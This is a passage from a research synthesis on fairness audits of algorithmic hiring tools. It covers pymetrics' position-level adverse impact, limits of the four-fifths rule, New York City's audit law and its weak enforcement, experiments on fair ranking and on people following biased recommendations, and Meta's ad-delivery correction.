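Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed their audit. The audit is good evidence that the company ran the test it described, but much weaker evidence about what happened to applicants, because the auditors did not examine the company's yearly checks on models in use. They had also agreed not to question the four-fifths rule and not to test combined groups such as Black women, and they did not assess whether the games predict performance at work.

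The auditors' main doubt was about the bias group, which contained only people who had applied to earlier clients and had chosen to state their race and sex. The company's data covered players from 191 countries and models for 16 of 23 major occupational groups, which suggests variety, but a varied group can still differ from the people who apply for a particular job in a particular city.

### Pooled results and what they can hide

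pymetrics' own researchers later looked at real applicants. They examined 60 models that the company had built for 26 employers in 2019 and 2020, covering about 400,000 candidates. The average impact ratio was 0.93 for Black candidates compared with white ones, 0.97 for Hispanic candidates compared with white ones, and 0.98 for women compared with men.

These averages are well above 0.8, but the Black–white ratios had a standard deviation of 0.10. If those ratios followed a bell curve, about one model in ten would have had a ratio below 0.8. Some of those low ratios would have been due to chance, so the figures don't establish whether there was a problem at particular jobs.

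A pooled result can hide a gap completely. Suppose the warehouse company uses one vendor to hire both analysts and packers.

| Job | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Black rate divided by white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 100 of 200 (50%) | 35 of 100 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Packer | 140 of 200 (70%) | 210 of 300 (70%) | 1.00 |
| Both jobs pooled | 240 of 400 (60%) | 245 of 400 (61%) | 1.02 |

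The tool recommends Black applicants less often than white applicants for the analyst job and equally often for the packer job. The analyst gap is statistically significant (z is about 2.5). Black applicants still come out slightly ahead in the total, because the packer results dilute the gap and Black applicants more often apply for the job with the higher recommendation rate.

Pooling can also create a gap that exists in neither job. If both jobs treated the groups equally but most Black applicants applied to be analysts, their pooled rate would be lower. Measuring each position separately is therefore both stricter and more accurate, provided each has enough applicants.

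### Results position by position

Bommasani and colleagues obtained pymetrics' records from December 2018 to December 2022. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

The pooled impact ratios were 0.97 for Hispanic applicants, 0.91 for Asian applicants and 0.90 for Black applicants, consistent with the company's own results.

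The researchers then applied the four-fifths rule and their significance test to each position that had at least 30 applicants who stated their race. With hundreds of tests, some gaps will look significant by chance, so they applied a correction that should keep false alarms to about 5% of the positions it flags.

| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications that went to these positions |
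|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The last column uses the corrected results. The 82 positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, and about 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If the models had recommended these applications at the rate of the most-selected group, they would have recommended 11,513 more. The 47 positions received 115,317 applications from Asian applicants, and the shortfall by the same comparison was 29,320.

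Chance does not explain the result for Black applicants. There were slightly fewer Hispanic applicants, and the researchers tested almost as many positions for them but found adverse impact in only six. Something about the models or the applicant pools affected Black and Asian applicants in particular.

Just under a quarter of the affected positions received 80% of the applications that Black applicants sent to such positions. Combining positions into broad occupations hid nearly all of the adverse impact, which remained visible only in architecture and engineering. Only 1.75% of positions had adverse impact against women overall, but 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, one of the combined race and sex groups that the 2020 audit had left out.

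### How far the findings go

The 10.6% refers to the 772 positions that the researchers could test for Black applicants. They could not test the other 974, so applying 10.6% to all 1,746 positions would be a guess. If none of the untested positions had a problem, the share of all positions would be 4.7%.

Race is missing for about 60% of applicants. pymetrics had told its auditors that more than 75% of players completed its survey, but each employer decided whether the company could collect this information. Much of the missing data therefore probably reflects employers' choices rather than applicants'. That reduces one source of error, since applicants who withhold their race may differ from those who state it, but it leaves some employers largely out of the analysis.

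Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the total harm because they missed affected applicants and positions. They probably did undercount the affected applications. Their percentage of affected positions could be too high or too low, depending on whether the untested positions resemble the tested ones.

Disparities can also go undetected in positions with few applicants. If a model recommends 50% of one group and 40% of another, the ratio of the two rates is 0.8, but the gap becomes statistically significant only with about 190 applicants in each group. Positions with many applicants are easier to flag, which may be one reason why the 10.6% of positions that were flagged received 25.9% of Black applicants' applications.

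Adverse impact is not proof of illegal discrimination. Whether the models picked good workers would matter to an employer's defence, but the researchers had no independent data on this. The four-fifths rule also has no legal force outside the United States, where many of the applicants were. Employers used the recommendations in different ways, though they probably rejected most people the models did not recommend.

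Bommasani and colleagues compare their figure with a field experiment in which 7% of positions discriminated against applicants with distinctively Black names. The experiment used otherwise comparable applications, whereas real applicants may differ in how they play pymetrics' games. The comparison therefore can't show whether pymetrics was better or worse than ordinary hiring.

### Why corrected models could still fail

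In the study, passing a test before launch did not guarantee a passing ratio at every position. The study doesn't show why, because it has no pre-launch ratio for each position to compare with the later one.

One explanation is covariate shift, meaning that applicants played differently from the bias group. For example, a model might recommend 70% of cautious players and 40% of the rest. If 50% of white players and 40% of Black players in the bias group are cautious, the selection rates are 55% and 52%, a ratio of 0.95. At one employer, 80% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants might be cautious, perhaps because the employer recruits the two groups from different places. The selection rates would then be 64% and 46%, a ratio of 0.72.

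Reuse of models is another possible cause. The 1,746 positions shared 555 models, or about three positions per model, and 42 models were used by more than one employer. A model might work for applicants to its original job but fail for applicants to the next. This would be easy to test with the company's records. If reuse was the cause, models should have failed more often at later jobs than at their first.

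Some passes could be misleading, because a developer who tries many models and stops at one that passes will sometimes choose one that passed by chance. With 10,000 people in five racial groups, though, the typical chance error in an impact ratio near 0.8 is only about 0.03. Chance could explain a later drop from 0.80 to 0.77, but probably not a drop to 0.60.

pymetrics also said that it checked models on real applicants every year and replaced those that failed. Wilson and colleagues considered this a reasonable safeguard against unusual applicant pools. If the checks looked at each model rather than each position, they could have missed the problem for the same reason that pooled results did. Even a check that worked perfectly would let up to a year of applications through first.

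The company might be able to say which explanation is right, but Harver, which acquired it in 2022, did not respond to Fortune's request for comment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'*).

When a vendor's correction fails, the failure can affect the same applicant at more than one employer. The vendor pymetrics kept game results for 330 days and reused them for later applications, so someone who applied to two employers that used the same model got the same score twice. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, about 21 (4%) received no recommendations, more than independent decisions would produce. This group is small, but the same pattern appeared at every number of applications the researchers checked. It did not appear in a field experiment with 108 large US companies that had no single vendor in common.

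### The four-fifths rule as a design target

pymetrics used the four-fifths rule in a way that its authors had not planned. US agencies wrote it in 1978 to decide which employers' past decisions deserved a closer look. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, examine what happens when developers turn it into a goal for future decisions. The instruction to the software becomes, in effect, to find the most accurate model whose impact ratio is at least 0.8.

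A ratio of selection rates depends on the applicants as well as the model. The developer has to guess who will apply, and a model with equal selection rates across groups in New York may not have them in Atlanta, or in New York a few years later. Raghavan and Kim warn that perhaps no useful model would pass in both cities. They conclude that a company can't certify a model in general and has to test it again wherever it is used. The position-level results for pymetrics, which came out later, are what one would expect from their argument.

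The target also gives developers some bad incentives. A company that worries about its ratio for one group can raise the measured ratio by adding well-qualified members of that group to its test data, without changing anything for applicants. If the test also requires statistical significance, the company can make a gap harder to detect by using a smaller dataset. The 2020 audit found no sign of such manipulation at pymetrics, but the auditors could not directly check how the company had put the bias group together.

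A hiring tool can also pass an audit if the cut-off is chosen conveniently. One group may rank well below another even though equal shares of both score above the cut-off. If recruiters work down the list from the top, they will see few people from the lower-ranked group, and comparing pass rates at the cut-off won't detect this.

The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. If an employer hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.75 and fails the four-fifths rule. If it hires 90% and 73%, the ratio is 0.81 and passes, even though the gap is 17 percentage points instead of 0.5. Raghavan and Kim doubt that the first procedure is obviously the greater threat to equal opportunity.

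A model that chooses people at random would pass too, since the rule doesn't test whether predictions are right. Raghavan and Kim therefore want developers to check, before launch, whether a model predicts equally well for each group. Developers can do this because their training data include outcomes, though prejudiced supervisors may have distorted that data.

The best argument for keeping selection rates as one of several tests is that comparing them does not involve supervisors' ratings, so supervisors' prejudice can't distort the result. The threat of a lawsuit over unequal rates also encourages developers to look for alternative models, and recent research has found that equally accurate models can differ considerably in how unequal their selection rates are. pymetrics' search for fairer models may therefore have reduced the gaps even at positions that failed. Checking this would require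 running an uncorrected model on the same applicants.

### New York City's audit law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotion unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The law defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" that tests the tool for disparate impact by race and sex. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, according to its *AEDT FAQ*.

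The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although it might face a lawsuit under other laws.

The auditor compares selection rates for tools that select people, and the share of each group scoring above the median for tools that give scores. An employer that interviews only the top tenth would learn little from the second comparison. Suppose the applicants are half Black and half white, and half of each group scores above the median. If the top tenth contains 14% of white applicants and 6% of Black applicants, the published ratio would be 1.00, but the ratio of Black to white interview rates would be 0.43.

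The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers and several jobs, so an employer can publish an audit that contains little or none of its own data. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's guidance does not distinguish between pooled and position-level ratios, and its worked example appears to pool all the data. An auditor who pooled the pymetrics data could have reported a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants without mentioning the 82 positions.

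### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent more than a year searching for reports of hiring-tool audits. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. In 62% of the audits, they could not identify the job for which the employer used the tool, so those audits cannot be used to compare positions.

Some employers' reports seemed to repeat the same results. The researchers think that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably published figures from shared analyses of tools made by HireVue, a large vendor of hiring software. The law permits this, but repeating a shared analysis in several reports does not provide evidence that a tool is fair at each employer.

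When there are too few real applications, auditors may use "test data" instead, as they did in 16% of the reports. Some of these auditors used a random number generator to produce applicants' scores. Random scores are roughly equal across groups whatever the tool does, so these audits contain no information about the tool.

Missing data was a much more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the auditor left those people out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that everyone with missing data belonged to the group in question:

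lowest possible rate = selected / (applicants + missing)

highest possible rate = (selected + missing) / (applicants + missing)

Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 applicants who identified as Black and 50% of white applicants, so the published ratio is 0.90. Another 50 applicants did not state their race. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 45/150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.60. If the tool selected them all instead, the rate would be 95/150, or 63%, which is higher than the rate for white applicants.

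On this assumption, the true values of 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is unlikely to hold. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed instead that people with missing data had the same racial mix as everyone else. This second estimate still allows for the tool having treated those people in the least favourable way, so both figures indicate how uncertain the ratios are, not how many tools fail.

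In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), which reported an earlier search, found that 96% of 386 published ratios were above 0.8. Both results can hold because each audit contains many ratios, especially when it combines race with sex, so a few low ratios can affect a large share of audits.

Neither figure represents hiring tools in general. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although nearly all of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tool. An employer with a bad result can conclude that it doesn't and publish nothing, and outsiders can't distinguish that employer from one with no such tool. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Only 13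 of the 25 reports found for 2023 had a successor for 2024.

### Weak enforcement

In December 2025 New York State's comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of New York City's first two years of enforcing its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints and checked compliance.

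The comptroller's auditors re-examined 32 companies that the city had reviewed and found 17 potential violations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (DCI itself audits hiring tools, and carried out several of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied.) The city had found only one problem at the same companies, according to a vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The potential violations would be failures to publish audits or notify candidates, so these figures don't show how many of the tools were biased.

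The city received just two complaints in two years. One likely reason, which also limits lawsuits, is that applicants often don't know that a tool has screened them (comptroller's newsletter, reprinted in 100 Percent Bronx 2025). A system that relies on complaints will therefore miss the employers that ignore the law most completely.

New York City has promised improvements and passed *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

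Better enforcement would produce more audits of the same kind. To reveal the gaps found at pymetrics, an audit would also have to report results for each position and the number of applicants whose race is unknown. To show whether a correction transferred, it would have to report the model's version and its ratio before launch. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers identify the version of each tool, keep old audits online and send copies to a public repository. These steps would make it possible to follow a model over time.

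Much of the data for position-level audits belongs to vendors, and pymetrics was unusual in sharing it. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing theirs. They suggest that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access, as the European Union already does for very large online platforms.

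## From the algorithm's output to the human decision

The audits of pymetrics measured what the software recommended, not whom employers hired. Recruiters can follow a recommendation, ignore it or correct for it, so making the software fairer doesn't necessarily make hiring fairer. Researchers have studied how people use recommendations by giving them different lists or advice and recording whom they chose, and by following real candidates through a hiring process.

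### How fair ranking works

Software that searches for candidates usually lists them by score, and people tend to choose from the top of a list, a tendency called position bias. If women score even slightly lower than men, most of them can end up where few recruiters look. Fair ranking moves candidates from an under-represented group up the list without changing the order within each group.

*What You See Is What You Get?* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that LinkedIn introduced for recruiters. The software scores everyone who matches a search, then arranges each page so that the share of women on it equals their share of all matching profiles. If women make up 40% of the matches, a page of 25 candidates will include about 10 women.

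Peng and colleagues tested whether gender-balanced lists of candidates lead to gender-balanced choices. More than 4,900 people each picked four of eight invented candidates to recommend to a friend. Showing equal numbers of men and women corrected the bias in some professions. For nannies and obstetrician-gynaecologists, no mix of men and women fully corrected it, which suggests that participants had firm preferences about gender in those jobs.

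### Experiments with reordered lists

Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, changed the order of the candidates instead of the mix. They asked 1,079 people to act as employers and rank their top four of ten candidates for each of three tasks: helping someone move house, staffing an event and shopping. The candidates' work records came from TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. Each list contained seven men and three women.

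Participants saw the candidates in TaskRabbit's order, a random order or a fair order. TaskRabbit's order had at most one woman in the top five, while the fair order put women second, fourth and sixth. The table shows the percentage of choices that went to women.

| Task | First choice: TaskRabbit | First choice: random | First choice: fair | All four choices: TaskRabbit | All four choices: random | All four choices: fair |
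|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | 10.3 | 22.0 | 27.7 | 23.3 | 27.3 | 28.5 |
| Event staffing | 15.6 | 22.3 | 28.7 | 29.9 | 30.5 | 32.4 |
| Shopping | 20.7 | 24.5 | 27.8 | 28.5 | 31.3 | 32.9 |

Fair ranking raised women's share of first choices by 7 to 17 percentage points, but their share of all four choices by only 3 to 5 points. Its effect would therefore be largest when an employer hires one person. Random order produced at least half of the increase in first choices, so much of the benefit came from removing TaskRabbit's order.

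Even the smaller increase can raise the impact ratio above the four-fifths threshold. With TaskRabbit's order, the average woman had a 31% chance of being among the four people chosen for moving, against 44% for the average man, an impact ratio of 0.71. With the fair order, the chances were 38% and 41%, a ratio of 0.93.

The effect of fair ranking depended heavily on who was on the list. In one list, the women had completed no tasks and the men had completed two at most. For moving jobs, fair ranking raised women's share of the four choices from 11.9% to 21.6%. In another list, most of the men had far more experience, and the share for moving jobs rose only from 16.5% to 18.4%. In the remaining list, the women's records were at least as good as the men's. Women received 49.2% of the choices for event staffing without fair ranking and 46.9% with it. A platform that tested fair ranking only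 on candidates with little experience would overestimate its effect elsewhere.

Sühr and colleagues also swapped the candidates' genders, so that each list had three men and seven women with otherwise identical records. With the fair order, the three men received 30.9% of the choices for moving jobs, compared with 28.5% for the women who held the same positions before the swap. For event staffing, the men received 27.6%, compared with 32.4% for the women. Candidates with the same record and position were therefore chosen more often as men for moving and as women for event staffing.

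Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply. The researchers searched for lists in which women ranked low, so fair ranking had more room to help than it would on a typical list. Some participants also wrote that they had favoured one gender for one task and made up for it in another, which an employer with a single vacancy can't do.

### When more visibility brings only equality

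Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2025), in *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, studied ethnicity instead of gender. They asked 142 people in Europe to shortlist candidates for ten jobs, including warehouse specialist and paediatric nurse. Half the candidates had European names and half non-European, and the researchers designed the two groups to be equally qualified. Participants saw 10 or 20 candidates and chose one or three.

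The candidates appeared in one of three orders. One followed their fitness for the job, as rated by people who could not see their names, employers or universities. A discriminatory order filled each place with a European candidate 80% of the time, while candidates from both groups remained. A positive-action order did the same for non-European candidates. Fabris and colleagues measured the result as:

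disparity = (European shortlisting rate − non-European shortlisting rate) / higher of the two rates

When European candidates do better, the disparity equals 1 minus the impact ratio. The disparity was 0.12 with the fitness order, 0.22 with the discriminatory order and 0.01 with positive action, which gives impact ratios of about 0.88, 0.78 and 0.99.

Positive action therefore nearly removed the gap, but it gave non-European candidates no advantage, even though they dominated the top of the list. The two orders differed most in the conditions where participants chose mostly from the top, with a disparity of 0.41 under the discriminatory order and 0.02 under positive action. The lists were mirror images, so if only position mattered, positive action should have produced an equally large gap in favor of non-European candidates. The figures instead suggest that participants preferred European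 candidates by about 0.2, and that the order of the list can double or cancel this preference. Software that gives both groups equal visibility would leave the preference in place.

Where participants relied less on position, the disparity was close to zero with either order. This suggests encouraging people to read further down the list might help. However, Fabris and colleagues sorted the conditions by how participants had behaved, so something else about those jobs or participants may explain the smaller disparity.

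The interface did affect how far down the list people looked. Participants chose someone from the bottom half 27% of the time when full profiles were visible, and 22% when they had to click for details. The type of job mattered more, with rates of 31% for jobs where candidates had similar qualifications, such as driver, and 18% for jobs where qualifications varied more, such as front-end developer. Some of that difference is reasonable, because a low position is more informative about a candidate when qualifications vary. Telling participants that AI had selected the candidates made no significant difference.

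The disadvantage also affected only some non-European candidates. Participants shortlisted 17% of European candidates, 18% of non-European candidates who had studied and worked in Europe, and 12% of non-European candidates with foreign employers and universities. Wording may explain part of this gap. The researchers used less common terms to describe the same experience for recent migrants, and these profiles received lower fitness ratings even when names and employers were hidden. A ranking that promotes everyone with a non-European name would help many people who weren't at a disadvantage, and hiding names would leave foreign employers visible.

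Most participants were not recruiters, so Fabris and colleagues also interviewed 12 people with recruiting experience. Four of them said they would look for candidates who already lived near the company. One called relocation risky and costly. This preference could persist however the list is reordered, and recruiters who answer to an employer may have stronger reasons to act on it than paid volunteers do.

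### Following biased advice

Some hiring software marks individual candidates as recommended. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (not the Wilson who audited pymetrics) tested how strongly these recommendations affect people's choices. They recruited 528 people in the United States to screen CVs for 16 jobs, eight high-status, such as nurse practitioner, and eight low-status, such as housekeeper.

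Each participant saw five male candidates at a time and had four minutes to choose three for an interview. Two were white, and another two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. These four were about equally qualified, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. Participants who didn't choose the unsuitable candidate had to pick either both white men and one of the other two, or one white man and both of the others.

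Participants first chose candidates without advice. They then received simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Neutral advice recommended one candidate from each racial group. Moderately biased advice matched or reversed the preferences of three real language models, and severely biased advice recommended candidates from only one group. The table shows how often the advice favoured white candidates and how often participants chose a white majority.

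| Advice | High-status jobs: advice | High-status jobs: participants | Low-status jobs: advice | Low-status jobs: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderately pro-white | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Severely pro-white | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Moderately pro-non-white | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severely pro-non-white | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

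Wilson and Caliskan (2025) report in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* that participants copied moderate bias in AI advice almost exactly and resisted severe bias only a little. Even participants who rated the advice as poor followed it. For high-status jobs, advice severely biased against white candidates made participants 44.6% less likely to prefer those candidates than when they had no advice. Wilson and Caliskan conclude that laws requiring a human in the decision do not address this influence.

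The results are more encouraging for attempts to correct the software. If people follow advice this closely, removing bias from the advice should remove most of the bias it adds to their decisions. However, participants showed no significant racial preference without advice either, so the experiment can't show whether neutral advice would restrain a prejudiced recruiter. The experiments with reordered lists suggest it might not.

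A test of unconscious attitudes may have reduced bias. Participants sorted words and pictures to show how strongly they associated racial groups with status, either before or after screening the CVs. The University of Washington reported that bias fell by 13% when the test came first. In the paper, this is only a trend; the order of the tasks did change how participants treated high- and low-status jobs, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant. The effect was also averaged over trials with and without advice, so it doesn't show that the test made people less likely to follow a biased model.

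The design probably made it unusually easy to follow the software's advice. The four suitable candidates were about equally good, so participants lost nothing by copying its recommendations. A recruiter who can see that the software did not recommend a much better candidate has a reason to disagree with it.

### Recruiters who corrected a list

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 jobs that recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each job, software recommends 100 people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The recruiters did not simply copy these recommendations. A recruiter can check the list or skip it, then searches the database and contacts about 23 candidates on average. The search results hide names, photographs and gender.

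Kaya and Bogers divided the rate at which recruiters contacted women in the database by the rate for men:

| How the candidates were chosen | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Software alone, if Jobindex had contacted the top of each list | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who checked the list, all contacts | 0.854 |
| – contacts from the list itself | 0.791 |
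| – contacts from their own later searches | 0.876 |

The recruiters narrowed the gap both when they chose from the list and when they searched for more people. Several differences from the Washington experiment could explain this. The recruiters were professionals, did not see candidates' names and could look beyond the software's suggestions.

It is less certain that checking the list made recruiters fairer. They chose when to check it, often based on the type of job, so the jobs where they checked it differed from the jobs where they didn't. The software's own ratio was already slightly higher for the jobs where recruiters checked the list, at 0.710 compared with 0.699 for all jobs. Randomly choosing which jobs came with a list would settle the question.

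The ratios also pool all occupations, so they could show a gap even if recruiters treated equally qualified people alike. Within job categories, they ranged from 0.37 in telecommunications to 3.19 in hairdressing and personal care.

Jobindex never retrained the software during the 27 months, yet the ratio for its top recommendations rose by about 0.002 a month, or roughly 0.06 in total. A single audit, unlike repeated measurement, would have missed this rise. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the mix of CVs in the database had changed.

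### Barcelona's hiring process from start to finish

Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, finds candidates for employers with software called TalentClue. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited the whole process using about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022. Each record pairs a candidate with a vacancy. The process has seven stages:

1. An employer submits a vacancy.
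2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
3. The analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords.
4. The analyst uses them to search TalentClue.
5. TalentClue returns the profiles that match.
6. The analyst reviews the profiles and draws up a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews people and makes the final decision.

Bias can enter at any stage. For example, an employer may ask for more experience than the job needs, or an analyst may choose keywords that are more common in men's profiles. TalentClue also lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age.

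The vendor did not tell the agency or the auditors how TalentClue matches and ranks profiles or how much weight it gives each piece of information. The vendor also withheld the results of any fairness tests it had run. The agency did not record which keywords and filters analysts used, whom the search left out, or why an analyst rejected someone. The auditors could therefore measure disparities but could not tell whether they came from the software, the analysts or the mix of candidates.

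Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, so the process looked fair to them overall. As with pymetrics, there were differences between kinds of job that can't be seen in the pooled results. The table shows women's shortlisting rate divided by men's.

| Type of vacancy | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 1.010 |
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 0.829 |
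| Part-time | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 0.758 |

In the middle salary band, analysts shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but 14.6% of those shortlisted. People aged 55 and over did not appear in the data, although they make up 15.6% of the city's workforce. Either the process excluded them or someone removed them when preparing the data.

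Even the overall parity is uncertain. The agency does not systematically collect data on what happens after it sends a shortlist to an employer, so its records of who got hired may be incomplete.

The gaps in shortlisting don't prove discrimination either, because the data contain nothing about candidates' skills or experience, and 24% of records don't state gender. Education may explain part of the difference. Analysts shortlisted people with higher qualifications about 40% less often than high school graduates, possibly because many vacancies were for entry-level jobs. Women were the majority in several of the more educated groups, so a preference for less educated candidates would have reduced women's shortlisting rate even if analysts ignored gender.

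The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. The overall rate also fell, from about 18% to 9%, and a gap measured in points tends to shrink when analysts shortlist fewer people. If men's and women's rates were equally far from the overall rate in each year, women's rate divided by men's would have risen from about 0.69 to 0.87. This ratio would not have changed if both rates had fallen by the same proportion, so women's relative position probably did improve. But the 2017 figure covers only the last four months of that year and may not be typical of the period before.

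Galdón-Clavell found no record of retraining or any deliberate change that could explain the improvement. The audit didn't test any bias mitigation, so it can't show whether one transferred. As with property tax in Cook County, though, someone comparing results before and after a mitigation could have credited it with a change that would have happened anyway.

The audit uses this result to argue that organisations should monitor fairness continuously, with support from independent evaluators. Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas, a company that audits algorithms and could benefit from this recommendation. The European Union funded the audit through the same research project that supported Fabris and colleagues, and the funding limited the audit's scope to bias and fairness.

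Monitoring would show when a gap changes, but not why. To find out whether a mitigation works, Barcelona Activa could apply it to a random half of new vacancies and compare the shortlists and hires with those from the other half. It would also have to start recording analysts' searches and employers' decisions.

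## Outside tests of Meta's correction to ad delivery

Hiring can become unequal before anyone applies, because people rarely apply for jobs they haven't heard of. Meta's software decides who sees each ad on Facebook and Instagram. Under a legal settlement, Meta began correcting this software for housing ads in 2023. It later extended the correction to job and credit ads. Outside researchers then tested the correction by running the same ads with and without it.

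### How an ad aimed at everyone can reach an unequal audience

An advertiser chooses whom an ad may reach, for instance all adults in a city. Each time one of these people could see an ad, Meta holds an automatic auction among the ads competing for that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

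total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Suppose a warehouse job ad has a bid of $2 and a quality score of 0.01, and the software predicts that 3% of men and 2% of women will click. The ad's total value is 0.07 for men and 0.05 for women. If the best rival ad is worth 0.06 in every auction, all of the men and none of the women see the job ad, although the employer wanted to reach both.

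Imana and colleagues credit Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues with being the first to isolate this effect, in 2019. The 2019 team ran pairs of ads in a way that separated the platform's choices from the advertiser's, and found audiences skewed by gender and race. Later audits found skews in job and education ads that may have broken anti-discrimination law.

Facebook had made an earlier correction under a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, in which it agreed to limit targeting options for housing ads and to modify a tool that finds people similar to an advertiser's existing customers. A later audit by Sapiezynski and colleagues found that the modified tool still produced biased audiences.

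### The settlement and the Variance Reduction System

The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022, alleging that its targeting options and delivery software discriminated in housing ads. The two sides settled the same day. Meta denied wrongdoing in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) but agreed to pay a $115,054 penalty, stop offering the modified tool for housing ads and build a Variance Reduction System (VRS).

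The VRS compares an ad's eligible audience with its actual audience. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and saw any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The actual audience is everyone in that group who saw this particular ad. The VRS calculates each group's share of impressions, where an impression is one display of an ad to one person. The settlement's "variance" is not the usual statistical quantity but the size of the mismatch:

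variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − delivered share|

If men and women should each get half of the impressions but men get 60%, the variance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10, or 10%. One impression in ten would have to move from men to women. Meta takes users' sex from their profiles. It estimates race or ethnicity from surnames and postcodes, using four categories: Black, Hispanic, white and other.

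The eligible shares give more weight to people who see more ads, so the VRS isn't designed to reach equal numbers of men and women. It also doesn't correct an advertiser's choices, so if an employer targets a mostly male audience, a mostly male delivery can have a variance of zero.

Once enough people have seen an ad, the VRS measures the variance and adjusts delivery by multiplying the advertiser's bid. It repeats this until the campaign ends. In the warehouse example, multiplying the bid by 1.5 in auctions for women would raise the ad's value from 0.05 to 0.07, so it would beat the rival. Multiplying it by 0.75 in auctions for men would lower the value from 0.07 to 0.055, so it would lose. This example is simplified, because the software that decides whether to raise or lower the bid doesn't receive anyone's sex or race. It uses a numerical summary of the person and the latest variance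 measurement to predict which adjustment will reduce the variance.

### What the official reports established

The parties set targets for coverage, the share of housing ads whose variance is at most 5% or 10%. The targets, which the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) listed in a letter to the court, rose in three steps during 2023. Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid and the department approved, checked whether Meta met them. The table covers ads with more than 1,000 impressions, which were the vast majority of housing ads.

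| Measure | Target for April 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Result, September–December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 82.6% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| Race, variance up to 10% | 72.2% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| Race, variance up to 5% | 54.3% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target in both periods, including the slightly lower targets for all ads with at least 300 impressions. It met the targets for race narrowly at first and by wider margins later.

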